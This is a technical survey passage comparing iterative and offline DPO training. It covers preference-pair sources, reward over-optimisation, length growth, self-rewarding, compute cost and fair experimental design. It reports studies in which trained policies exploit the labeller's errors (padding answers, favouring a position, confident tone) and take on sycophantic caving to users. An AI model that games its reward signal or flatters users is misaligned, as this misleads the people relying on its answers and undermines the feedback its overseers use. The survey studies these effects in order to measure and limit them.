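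Preference pairs can pass on an unwanted trait even when none of them displays it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and then objected to their correct answers. Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. The rate was 35% after training on only the pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, and 0.6% when the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs were swapped.

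Blank and colleagues found no examples of such caving in to the user in the preference data. But Qwen3-32B caves in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and across 15 pairs of teachers, the ratio of the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models. The GPT-judged pairs from many models had less than half the effect of the full dataset.

On-policy pairs avoid this bias because the same model writes both responses. A habit can then predict the label only if the labeller favours it or it tends to accompany better answers.

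### An offline success with on-policy pairs

Some results that developers present as successes for offline training use the policy's own responses. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to answer hard questions through repeated web searches. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 records of successful searches by stronger models. The fine-tuned model then attempted each task several times, and a language model graded the attempts. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave about 21,000 pairs for a single stage of DPO.

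DPO improved OffSeeker's scores on all six tests, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. On BrowseComp-ZH, a set of difficult Chinese search questions, its score rose from 24.2 to 26.6, just above the 25.5 of WebSailor-32B, a larger agent trained with online reinforcement learning. Compared with WebExplorer-8B, an online-trained agent of the same size, OffSeeker scored higher on three tests and lower on the other three.

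The pairs in OffSeeker were on-policy when training began, so the paper supports sampling once from the starting model rather than using pairs from other models. Zhou and colleagues did not compare this with refreshing the pairs during training. Their results table also shows that online training can add much more. Reinforcement learning raised WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, from 28.3 to 44.1 on BrowseComp-ZH, although it did not improve the smaller DeepDive-9B on that test.

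### Choosing a source

The evidence supports different sources in different conditions, with varying confidence.

| Condition | Best-supported choice | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The labeller clearly prefers other models' responses to the policy's | Off-policy pairs first | Moderate: a large effect on Zephyr, but only tiny differences on the other weak models |
| The policy has learned from those pairs and now wins more comparisons | Switch to on-policy pairs | Moderate: a large gain for Zephyr with DPO, but a collapse for Llama-3 with SLiC |
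| The policy has already had good preference training | On-policy pairs | Fairly firm for 8-billion-parameter Llama chat models, where Lanchantin and colleagues and Kim and colleagues also found gains |
| A good off-policy set already exists | Add 10% to 20% on-policy responses | Tentative: one policy and mainly one benchmark |
| No strong model or judge is available | Pairs from a weak and a weaker model, preferably with several models of each kind | Disputed: Geng and colleagues and Curci and colleagues disagree |

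A developer can check the first condition by having the labeller compare only a few hundred responses from each source and correcting for length. It is harder to choose between a carefully built off-policy set, like the one for Olmo 3, and several rounds of on-policy pairs, because none of these studies trained the same model both ways with the same number of labels.

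## What goes wrong over repeated rounds?

A policy that trains repeatedly on its own responses can build on the labeller's bad judgements as well as the good ones. Each round starts from the policy the previous round produced, so a small bias in the labels can grow. The responses also become more alike, so the labeller has fewer differences to compare.

### Rewarding the labeller's errors

Every labeller overrates some responses, and picking the best of several tends to select them. Suppose each response's score is its true quality plus an error, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The best of eight responses then scores about 2.0 above average, of which 1.0 is quality and 1.0 is error. If training makes the responses more similar, so that the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.5, the best response scores about 1.6 above average, but only 0.3 of that is quality. The labeller's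 choices then depend mostly on its errors, even though those errors are no larger than before.

The labeller's errors do harm when they favour a trait the policy can copy, such as a confident tone, because the policy can't learn purely random errors. DPO makes the trait more common, so all eight responses in the next round show more of it, and the one the labeller prefers shows more still. This leads to over-optimisation, in which the labeller's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

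One remedy is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using PPO instead of DPO and a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter "gold" model labelled them in place of people. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on these labels and optimised the policy against it.

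In round one, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. Wolf and colleagues retrained the reward model in every later round, so round one is the closest the experiment comes to testing continued training against a fixed reward model. By round four, policies that restarted from the original fine-tuned model kept a positive gold score even at that divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

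The best reward models were trained on the preferences from every round so far, but by round four this gave them four times as much data as a model trained only on the newest preferences. When Wolf and colleagues sampled from all the rounds but kept the total amount of data constant, the advantage over using only the newest preferences was slight, so the amount of data probably mattered most.

Restarting the policy from the fine-tuned model each round was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in round two, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three or four. Starting from a blend of old and new parameters gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

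These results are a warning for iterative DPO, which usually continues from the latest policy. Most of the chat experiments also keep one reward model throughout, so they lack the protection of retraining it. But the policy in these results was tiny, and the KL penalty was so weak (a beta of 0.0001) that the policy could move much further than DPO policies normally do.

Over-optimisation also happens in offline training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of beta. As the policies moved away from the starting model, their win rates rose and then fell. Under a loose constraint (low beta), most runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass over the data. The smallest model over-optimised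 almost immediately, and IPO was the least affected of the three losses.

A formula from earlier work on RLHF fitted these curves well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where $R$ is performance and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Performance peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the evidence supports a peak more strongly than it supports this exact shape.

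Offline DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the policy can still drift towards bad responses that no pair contains. Training on the same pairs again can make this worse. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, took a Zephyr model already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback and trained it for two more rounds on about 10,000 of those pairs. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 13.4%, then dropped to 5.0%. A Llama-3-8B model trained the same way improved slightly in both rounds, from 18.2% to 21.0%, so the collapse isn't inevitable.

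### Longer and longer answers

Growing length is the easiest form of over-optimisation to see. If the labeller slightly favours long answers, the chosen response in each pair tends to be the longer one. Training on these pairs makes the policy's typical answer longer, and the next round compares those longer answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on its own grades. Its average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 after one round of DPO (a 42% increase) and to 2,552 after two (a further 64%).

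Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, measured both the problem and a remedy. They trained OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three rounds and replaced the reference model each time. The first round used other models' responses from Nectar. In the later rounds, the policy wrote two responses per prompt and a reward model ranked them. From round two, the remedy added a length term to the DPO loss:

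$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_c - \hat r_r + \alpha\,(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big),$$

where $\hat r_c$ and $\hat r_r$ are the implicit rewards, $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens, and $\alpha$ was 0.02. If the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the new term adds 1.0. The implicit rewards then need to differ by only 1.2 to give the preference a probability of 90%, instead of the usual 2.2. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, they must differ by 3.2. The policy therefore learns more from preferences that length can't explain.

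| Training | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 | Ordinary AlpacaEval 2 | Average length in characters | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 | 13.0% |
| One round of DPO | 29.6% | 30.4% | not given | 22.1% |
| Three rounds, no penalty | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 | 18.1% |
| Three rounds, length penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 | 20.7% |

Without the length penalty, the ordinary win rate was 12 points higher than the length-controlled one, and the answers contained meaningless repetition. With the penalty, the two rates were almost equal. However, both three-round models scored lower on Arena-Hard than one round of DPO. The penalised model's accuracy on GSM8K also fell, from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third.

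A developer can instead correct the labels. Chen and colleagues subtracted a per-character penalty from each response's score before choosing the best and worst of 16. Without the penalty, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. The researchers searched for a penalty that brought this difference close to zero, then trained Zephyr for one round.

| Length penalty | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length in characters |
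|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 15.4% | 2,570 |
| Balanced | 18.9% | 19.3% | 2,109 |
| Twice the balanced value | 14.4% | 9.1% | 876 |

Doubling the penalty cut the answers to less than half the balanced length and lost most of the gain, so the penalty's strength needs tuning for each labeller.

Later evidence suggests that growth in answer length can also level off by itself. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B without a length penalty. The average answer on AlpacaEval grew by 243 characters in the first round, then by 222, 76 and 17.

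### Responses that grow alike

Training concentrates probability on responses that score well, so the best and worst responses in a batch become harder to tell apart. In Wang and colleagues' self-rewarding runs, the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank to a ninth of its original size over four rounds. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses from every round, so a change in the policy's grading can't explain the fall. The network's internal representations of chosen and rejected responses also became more similar.

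Wang and colleagues argue that this similarity makes the DPO gradient vanish. The gradient depends on the difference between the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. They prove that this difference is at most the distance between the two responses' representations times some factor, so it shrinks to zero if the representations converge and the factor stays bounded.

A small gradient alone needn't stop training, because the Adam optimiser compensates for it. Less reliable labels are probably the more serious problem. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller picks the better response 88% of the time when the reward gap is 2, but only 56% of the time when the gap is a ninth as large, so the policy then trains on labels that are close to random.

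The predicted collapse did not occur within four rounds. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval rose from 8.7% before DPO to 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9% in successive rounds. Arena-Hard scores rose to 9.4% in round three, then fell to 8.8% in round four, a drop well within the margin of error.

Supervised fine-tuning, as well as repeated DPO, can reduce output diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two versions of a model, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three stages of training on different data. Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in Think and 38% in Instruct, averaged over 15 tasks. DPO then removed more from Instruct, which had more left, but slightly increased diversity on a few maths and coding tasks. The outputs lost more variety in meaning than in wording, so counting distinct words could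 miss the loss.

These measurements cover stages of training, not rounds of DPO. *DIVE* (2025) tracks several diversity measures from round to round on GSM8K and MATH, as part of a method for preserving diversity during self-improvement. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) selects preference pairs for variety as well as quality. Pang and colleagues responded more simply, by raising the sampling temperature.

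### A policy that grades itself

Self-rewarding makes all of these problems harder to detect, because the same network writes the responses and labels them. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 example answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. For each new prompt, the model wrote four responses and graded each one out of 5 three times, using a checklist of qualities such as relevance and clarity. The researchers averaged the three grades, paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and discarded the pair if the scores were equal.

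| Model | Training | Ordinary win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 | Supervised fine-tuning | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| Iteration 2 | DPO on 3,964 self-graded pairs | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| Iteration 3 | DPO on 6,942 self-graded pairs | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The paper describes three iterations, but only the last two use DPO. The win rates aren't corrected for length, and the answers more than doubled in length across the iterations. Still, Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later models when they judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

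The model became a slightly better judge without any new examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues hoped such gains could build on each other over repeated rounds, although they expected them to level off in practice. They suggest that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. That fits the weaker results on reasoning, where GSM8K accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds of DPO.

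*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran self-rewarding for longer, with a length control that kept answers near 2,000 characters. The length-controlled win rate was 26.9% after one round, then 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%, so the last round added only 0.6 points. In the paper's own method, the model also judges its own judgements, and in the first two rounds it trains on pairs of better and worse judgements. This version reached 39.4% after four rounds and gained 4 points in the last, so better judging seems to delay saturation.

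Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the preference pairs instead. As the policy improves, its worst response improves along with its best. To fix this, they sample seven responses from the current policy and seven from the original fine-tuned model, and use the worst of the 14 as the rejected response. They also train a temporary "future" model on these pairs and replace the chosen response with that model's best response if the latter scores higher. Because each round involves two DPO runs, they compare two rounds of this method with four of ordinary self-rewarding.

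The new method reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.9%, compared with 19.9% for self-rewarding. Using the original model's responses as the rejected ones, without the future model, gave 25.7% after four rounds, so old rejected responses account for most of the gain. Some of that gain may come from having more responses to choose from, since the worst of 14 should be further below average than the worst of seven. The advantage was smaller on Llama 3.1 70B, where the new method reached 38.7% and self-rewarding reached 35.6%.

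Old rejected responses have a drawback that these scores may not reflect. If the policy develops a new bad habit, the original model's responses won't contain it, so DPO will have fewer chances to penalise it. Wang and colleagues partly guard against this by rejecting the current policy's worst response whenever it scores lower than every response from the original model.

### Using DPO's own reward as the labeller

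Chen and colleagues removed the grading prompt. Their method, DICE, starts from a model already trained with DPO and ranks its new responses by implicit reward. This reward compares the latest policy with the previous one, so it measures which responses the last round of training made more likely.

In the ideal case, this adds nothing new. Let $\pi_0$ be the model before the first DPO run and $\pi_1$ the model after it. The implicit reward is $\beta \log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$. Putting this into the formula for the best policy, with $\pi_1$ as the new reference and the same beta, gives

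$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The next round repeats the last change to the policy. Like any reset of the reference model, this is equivalent to halving beta. It therefore amplifies whatever the model learned from the original pairs, including its errors.

DICE still improved both models in each of two rounds. Zephyr rose from 12.7% to 19.0% and then 20.7% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, and Llama-3-8B rose from 18.2% to 25.1% and then 27.5%. Asking the same models to grade their own responses gave only 14.1% for Zephyr and 21.8% for Llama-3-8B after two rounds. Chen and colleagues suspect that whole-number grades from 0 to 5 are too coarse to separate good responses.

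Most of Zephyr's gain depended on the length penalty. Without the penalty or any original pairs, one round raised the length-controlled win rate by only 0.6 points, compared with 6.2 with the penalty. The penalty is a preference that the developer adds, so DICE doesn't improve the model through its own judgement alone.

Replaying old preferences also helped. The best mixture in the Zephyr runs took half of its pairs from the original dataset, so the policy kept training on preferences that its own errors couldn't alter. Even so, Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds.

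They also report that the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs, while a separate reward model trained on the same preferences agreed on 62.4%. The test pairs probably favoured the implicit reward, because they came from the set that DICE had built by using that reward to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the studies in which explicit reward models judged better.

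### What an outside labeller or a checker changes

An outside labeller can provide information that the policy lacks. Wang and colleagues replaced self-grading with AutoJ, a model built for judging responses. The 6-billion-parameter version gave about the same results as self-grading, while the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better, both for ordinary self-rewarding and for their own method. Using a separate judge therefore helped little by itself, and the quality of the judgements mattered more.

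The model can still exploit a fixed outside labeller, as the length results show. Bad labels also do more damage when every round uses them, as in Zhang and colleagues' runs with 45% of the labels reversed. Collecting new human preferences on the latest responses, as Meta did for Llama 3, is the strongest protection, because people can penalise a habit that the old reward model scored highly.

An answer checker applies the same standard in every round. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), by contrast, describes existing self-rewarding methods as performing poorly in maths. It's also easy to see when a checker's signal has run out, because no pairs are left once the policy gets every attempt right. But training with a checker can still be unstable, and some of Lanchantin and colleagues' maths runs collapsed.

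### When to stop

Most published runs end after two to four rounds, often before a clear peak.

| Run | Labeller | Rounds | What happened at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, GSM8K | Answer checker | 4 | Last round added 0.5 points |
| Self-rewarding in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | The policy itself | 4 | Last round added 0.6 points |
| Meta-rewarding | The policy itself | 4 | Last round added 4.0 points |
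| Self-rewarding in Wang and colleagues | The policy itself | 4 | AlpacaEval still rising, Arena-Hard flat |
| Chen and colleagues | Implicit reward | 2 in the main results | No continued gains beyond three |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, with length penalty | Reward model | 3 | AlpacaEval up 8.4 points, GSM8K down 0.6 |
| Wolf and colleagues, PPO | Reward model, retrained each round | 4 | Gains flattened after three |

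Three rounds is a reasonable first plan for a chat model with a fixed labeller, but the table doesn't show that further rounds wouldn't help. Kim and colleagues' small summarisation model was still improving after five rounds. A single round without improvement is weak evidence that training has peaked, because changing the random seed can shift win rates considerably.

DPO's training metrics are poor guides to response quality. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, win rate had no clear relationship with either the DPO loss or the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs. The labeller's average score normally rises whether or not the responses improve.

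A developer needs a second judge that supplied none of the labels, and ideally some human ratings. If the labeller's score rises while the second judge's stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the labeller. Averages can hide the start of this, so it makes sense to also read some of the responses the labeller scores highest. Wolf and colleagues found that the distributions of their reward model's scores and the gold model's scores grew further apart at high KL divergence, and that the averages didn't fully show this mismatch.

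Answer length and the gap between ordinary and length-controlled win rates give early warning of padding. The share of ties and the score gap between chosen and rejected responses show whether the pairs are still useful for training. Tests of skills that the labeller doesn't assess, such as maths for a chat model, can reveal losses like the 8-point drop on GSM8K in the length-penalty experiment.

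These checks should run within each round as well as between rounds, because a policy can peak early in a single pass. Yuan and colleagues saved their model every 200 updates and used Claude 2 to compare each version's answers to 253 prompts with the previous version's. If a check fails, Wolf and colleagues' results suggest retraining the original fine-tuned model on the preferences collected so far, since their over-optimised policies rarely recovered with further training.

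## What does regeneration cost, and what makes a comparison fair?

Every extra round of iterative DPO takes computation, and how much more it takes than offline DPO depends on where the offline preference pairs come from. Offline DPO needs computation only for training if the developer can download suitable pairs, but it also needs computation for generation and scoring if the developer samples pairs from the starting model.

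### One round, counted in operations

By a common rule of thumb, a language model needs about 2 operations per parameter to read or write a token, and about 6 to train on it. Take a policy with 8 billion parameters, a reward model of the same size and 20,000 prompts. The policy writes five responses of 500 tokens to each prompt, the reward model scores all five, and DPO trains on the best and the worst. Ignoring the tokens in the prompts themselves, the round costs:

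| Step | Tokens | Operations per parameter per token | Total, in units of $10^{18}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write five responses per prompt | 50 million | 2 | 0.80 |
| Score them | 50 million | 2 | 0.80 |
| Train the policy on one pair per prompt | 20 million | 6 | 0.96 |
| Run the reference model on the same pairs | 20 million | 2 | 0.32 |
| Whole round | | | 2.88 |

Training on ready-made pairs needs only the last two steps, or $1.28 \times 10^{18}$ operations, so the round with fresh pairs takes 2.25 times as many operations. A GPU that sustained $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would take two hours for the whole round and 53 minutes for the training alone.

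With $K$ responses per prompt, the ratio of a round's compute to that of training on ready-made pairs is $1 + K/4$, which is 3 for eight responses and 5 for sixteen. An answer checker uses almost no compute and lowers the ratio to $1 + K/8$. A larger reward model raises it. One with 70 billion parameters would need $7 \times 10^{18}$ operations to score the same responses, and the ratio would be about 7. Tang and colleagues expect a larger labeller to widen online training's lead, but point out that it also increases the extra compute.

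The formula roughly matches the training times Zhang and colleagues measured. Their iterative run took 2.9 times as long as offline DPO, and the formula gives a ratio of 3 for the eight responses they sampled per prompt. The match is partly luck, because the formula leaves out training the reward model and assumes every operation takes equally long.

If the offline pairs also come from the starting model, the difference in compute disappears. Three rounds with 20,000 prompts each need $8.64 \times 10^{18}$ operations, and so does an offline run that samples responses to all 60,000 prompts before training. Regenerating pairs each round then adds only the work of coordinating generation with training. An offline run saves compute only by reusing pairs. Generating one batch of 20,000 pairs and making three passes over it takes $5.44 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or $4.80 \times 10^{18}$ if the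 developer stores the reference model's log-probabilities after the first pass.

### What the count leaves out

Generation is slower than you would expect from its operation count. A model can process all the tokens of a finished response at once, but it has to write a new response one token at a time, reading all its parameters from memory at each step. Writing many responses in parallel reduces this delay but doesn't eliminate it. If generation ran at a tenth of the assumed speed, writing the responses in the example would take 5.6 hours instead of 33 minutes, and the round would take almost 8 times as long as training on ready-made pairs.

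Some hardware may also sit idle. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another 8 for generation and other inference. If the two groups take turns, each is idle while the other runs. A longer synchronisation interval lets the generation GPUs produce responses to all the prompts for that interval in parallel, and asynchronous generation lets training and generation overlap.

Each refresh also copies the policy's weights to the generating GPUs. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes. Over the 1,500 updates of the chat experiment, refreshing at every update would copy 24 terabytes, compared with 2.4 terabytes for refreshing every 10 updates. Lanchantin and colleagues say the speed-up from less frequent refreshing depends on the implementation, and report no training times.

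Human labels can cost far more than the computation. Finding the best and worst of five responses takes up to six pairwise comparisons, or up to 120,000 for 20,000 prompts, unless annotators rank all five together. At an illustrative ten cents per comparison, the labels would cost 12,000 dollars for a round that needs only hours of GPU time. Using GPT-4o instead would cost about 740 dollars for 20,000 prompts, based on the price of labelling the original Tülu 3 pairs.

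Human labellers also take time, and a policy can't train on new labels until they arrive. A few large rounds of human labelling are therefore much more practical than constantly refreshing the data.

### Differences in the data

Whether regeneration is worth the resources it uses depends on how much of the measured gain it produces, but most published comparisons change something else at the same time.

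A comparison favours iterative DPO if the labeller was trained on more preferences than the offline run, as in the chat experiment by Dong et al. One control is to train the labeller on only the offline pairs, as Tang et al., Swamy et al. and Zhang et al. did. This tests whether labelling new responses can help without additional preference data. Lanchantin et al. and Sun et al. instead used the same outside labeller to rank both the offline pairs and the new responses, which tests what new responses add for a developer who already has a good labeller.

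The iterative run also usually benefits from extra prompts or pairs, since each round tends to bring new ones, but the size of the benefit varies. Nearly tripling the training set barely helped online DPO in Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiment. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO on 1,000 chat prompts reached 62.8% on length-controlled AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the judge, while a model trained first on maths and then on 100,000 chat samples reached 78.8%. The maths stage and longer training may account for part of the 16-point difference, but more varied chat prompts could also have contributed. A fair comparison gives both runs the same prompts and the same number of distinct pairs, so the offline run must sample all its pairs in advance.

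The source of the offline responses can bias the comparison in either direction. Using an outside dataset usually makes iterative DPO look better if the policy already writes well, but it can favour the offline run if the policy is weaker, as with Zephyr. Adding an offline run on pairs sampled once from the starting policy controls for this.

### Differences in training

Resetting the reference model each round loosens the constraint on the policy, as if beta were smaller. This helps the iterative run if the offline policy would also have improved by moving further from its starting point, but it can hurt once the policy starts to over-optimise. The simplest control is to keep one reference model throughout. Researchers who want to test resets can lower the offline run's beta to match, or compare the policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

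A fair comparison gives each method a search of the same size, because tuning favours whichever method gets more of it. Tang and colleagues searched over settings only for offline training, but their single online setting came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on summaries. Summaries were one of the two tasks where online training had its largest lead. Swamy and colleagues also focused on tuning offline DPO, which scored much higher than in earlier papers, and then used the same settings for online DPO. Shared settings can still favour one method, because fresh pairs may work best with a different beta from outside pairs.

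Repeated passes over a small dataset usually hurt the offline run, but stopping after one pass can also be unfair if the policy is still improving. Sampling all the pairs in advance avoids the repetition, and evaluating the policy throughout training shows whether it has finished learning.

### Differences in scoring

Researchers normally save several versions of a policy during training and report one. If they choose the version that the labeller scores highest, it may be one that exploits the labeller's errors. An independent judge would then underrate the method, because an earlier version might have been better, while a judge with the labeller's biases would overrate it. Iterative runs are more prone to both problems because their responses adapt to the labeller.

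Choosing the version that does best on the final test inflates the score. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a random error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Both methods should therefore have the same number of saved versions, and researchers should choose each method's best version using separate prompts and a judge that supplied no labels. Tang and colleagues avoided choosing a single version by plotting versions from different stages of training.

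Growth in answer length usually favours iterative DPO, because the effect of a labeller's preference for long answers can build up over the rounds. But training on outside responses can also make a policy write more. In Sun and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3 and Zephyr, the source of pairs that produced the higher length-controlled win rate also produced longer answers in five of six comparisons. The table shows the first round.

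| Policy | Training pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Its own responses | 34.0% | 2,014 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 27.7% | 1,605 |
| Zephyr-7B | Its own responses | 13.7% | 1,278 |
| Zephyr-7B | UltraFeedback | 20.8% | 1,903 |

Longer answers may contain more useful detail, so this doesn't mean that length caused the differences. But the length correction is imperfect, and the remaining bias could explain part of the apparent disagreement between the two models. Balancing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses in every run would reduce this bias, as would a firm length limit. Swamy and colleagues allowed at most 53 tokens per summary, which left little room for padding.

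When the judge has the same preferences as the labeller, the comparison favours the method whose outputs best match the labeller's preferences, usually the iterative one. In the controlled experiments by Tang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, for example, the labeller was trained on the judge's labels.

Tang and colleagues found that online training easily exploited their labeller's slight bias towards one position in a pair, so they ran every comparison in both orders. Human ratings or several unrelated judges make such flaws easier to detect. Swamy and colleagues also scored policies without a judge, by measuring how well each policy fitted the human preferences and subtracting a KL penalty. By this measure, a step of online DPO still improved the offline policy.

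Random variation between training runs can make a small difference between methods look meaningful, even though it doesn't favour either one. When Tang and colleagues replayed the data from an online run, missing one or two batches made the learning curves diverge drastically. If scores from repeated runs of each method have a standard deviation of 2 points, a difference between two single runs has to reach about 5.5 points to be significant at the 5% level. With three runs of each method, the threshold falls to about 3.2 points. Adding test prompts makes each score more precise but doesn't remove the need for repeated training runs.

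### What the main studies controlled

The next table lists the controls that each study clearly applied and the main problems that remain.

| Study | Clearly controlled | Main problems left |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Labeller's training data; prompts; fixed reference model; thorough offline tuning; results from many saved versions | Judge also labelled the original pairs; no length correction; no repeated seeds reported |
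| Swamy and colleagues | Labeller's training data; prompts; number of updates; offline tuning; second offline pass; length limit; three seeds | Other models wrote the main offline pairs; reference model changed when online DPO followed offline DPO |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Same labeller; same prompts; offline responses from the starting model; separate judges; length correction on AlpacaEval | Reference model reset only in refreshed maths runs; repeated pairs and selection by the labeller's score in chat; no repeated training runs reported |
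| Sun and colleagues | Same labeller for both sources; length-controlled win rates; separate judge | No once-sampled run to match two on-policy rounds; sources differ in quality and variety |
| Zhang and colleagues | Labeller's training data; starting model; similar number of updates | Another model wrote the offline pairs; judge also labelled them; no error ranges for win rates |

Only Lanchantin et al. used the policy's own responses in their main offline run, so theirs is the most direct test of refreshing those responses. Tang et al. and Swamy et al. provide better evidence that poor tuning of the offline method doesn't explain the gap.

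### Equal in what sense?

Researchers also have to decide what to hold equal between the two runs. Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence and explicitly gave compute a lower priority. Their comparison shows how much each method improves the policy for a given distance from the starting model. A comparison at equal compute is more useful to a developer with a fixed number of GPU-hours, while one who pays annotators would rather see the methods compared using the same number of labels.

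Methods can rank differently under these standards. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, three rounds of iterative DPO had an average win rate 4.7 points above that of DP3O, their offline method. But DP3O finished in 1.55 hours. Iterative DPO was still 6.1 points below it after two rounds, which took about two hours if all the rounds were equally long. A developer with a two-hour limit might do better with smaller rounds, so a fair test at equal compute needs runs designed for the limit.

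Comparing runs at equal KL divergence can also change the conclusion. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' PPO runs, older samples made results worse at an equal number of updates but not at equal KL divergence.

KL divergence is a limited standard because two policies can be equally far from the starting model after moving in different directions, one towards better answers and the other towards longer ones. KL values are also comparable only between policies with the same starting model, so Tang and colleagues warn against comparing them between policies of different sizes.

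A comparison with equal labels can match either the number of human judgements or the total number of scores. A developer who pays annotators would count only human judgements, and by that count iterative DPO with recycled labels uses exactly as many as offline DPO. A developer who pays for each call to a judge model would count every score. Three rounds in the cost example use 300,000 scores, while an offline run on 60,000 ready-made pairs needs only the labels that came with them.

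### A fair experiment

A larger experiment can extend the four-run test of labellers and sampling by also varying the source of the responses and how often they change. Each row below differs from the previous one in a single respect.

| Responses from | Refreshed | What the change from the previous row tests |
|---|---|---|
| Other models | Never | Starting point for the comparison |
| The starting policy | Never | Training on the policy's own text |
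| The current policy | Every 156 updates, in three rounds | Refreshing |
| The current policy | Every 10 updates | Refreshing often |

Researchers would run each row with three kinds of labels, making 12 combinations. Before the experiment, a strong judge would stand in for people and label a set of pairs from the starting policy. As in the four-run test, an explicit and an implicit reward model trained on those pairs would supply two kinds of recycled labels. The strong judge would supply the third kind, new labels.

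Every combination would use the same 60,000 prompts, with five responses and one pair per prompt. The policy would train on each pair once in batches of 128, which takes 469 updates. All runs would keep the starting model as the reference. Testing four values of beta with three random seeds for each combination would take 144 runs. A separate judge would choose the best beta for each combination on validation prompts, and other judges or human raters would give the final scores.

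Under the earlier compute assumptions, the experiment needs about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 860 GPU-hours. If generation runs at a tenth of the assumed speed, it needs about 3,000 GPU-hours. A larger judge would increase the total, while sharing once-sampled responses between the runs that use them would reduce it. The experiment is much larger than most academic comparisons, but a well-equipped group could run it.

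For about ten saved versions of each policy, researchers would record the score, the compute used so far and the KL divergence from the starting model. Tang and colleagues estimate that divergence by sampling a response $y_i$ to each of $n$ prompts $x_i$ and adding up the divergence at every token:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i, y_{i,<t}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})\big).$$

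Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $y_{i,<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. Each term compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, which gives more information than comparing them only for the token the policy chose. The calculation uses 256 prompts for most policies.

The learning rate should stay constant after a short warm-up. Many recipes lower it towards the end of training, but then a checkpoint saved halfway would do worse than a run planned to stop there, which would make the plot against compute misleading.

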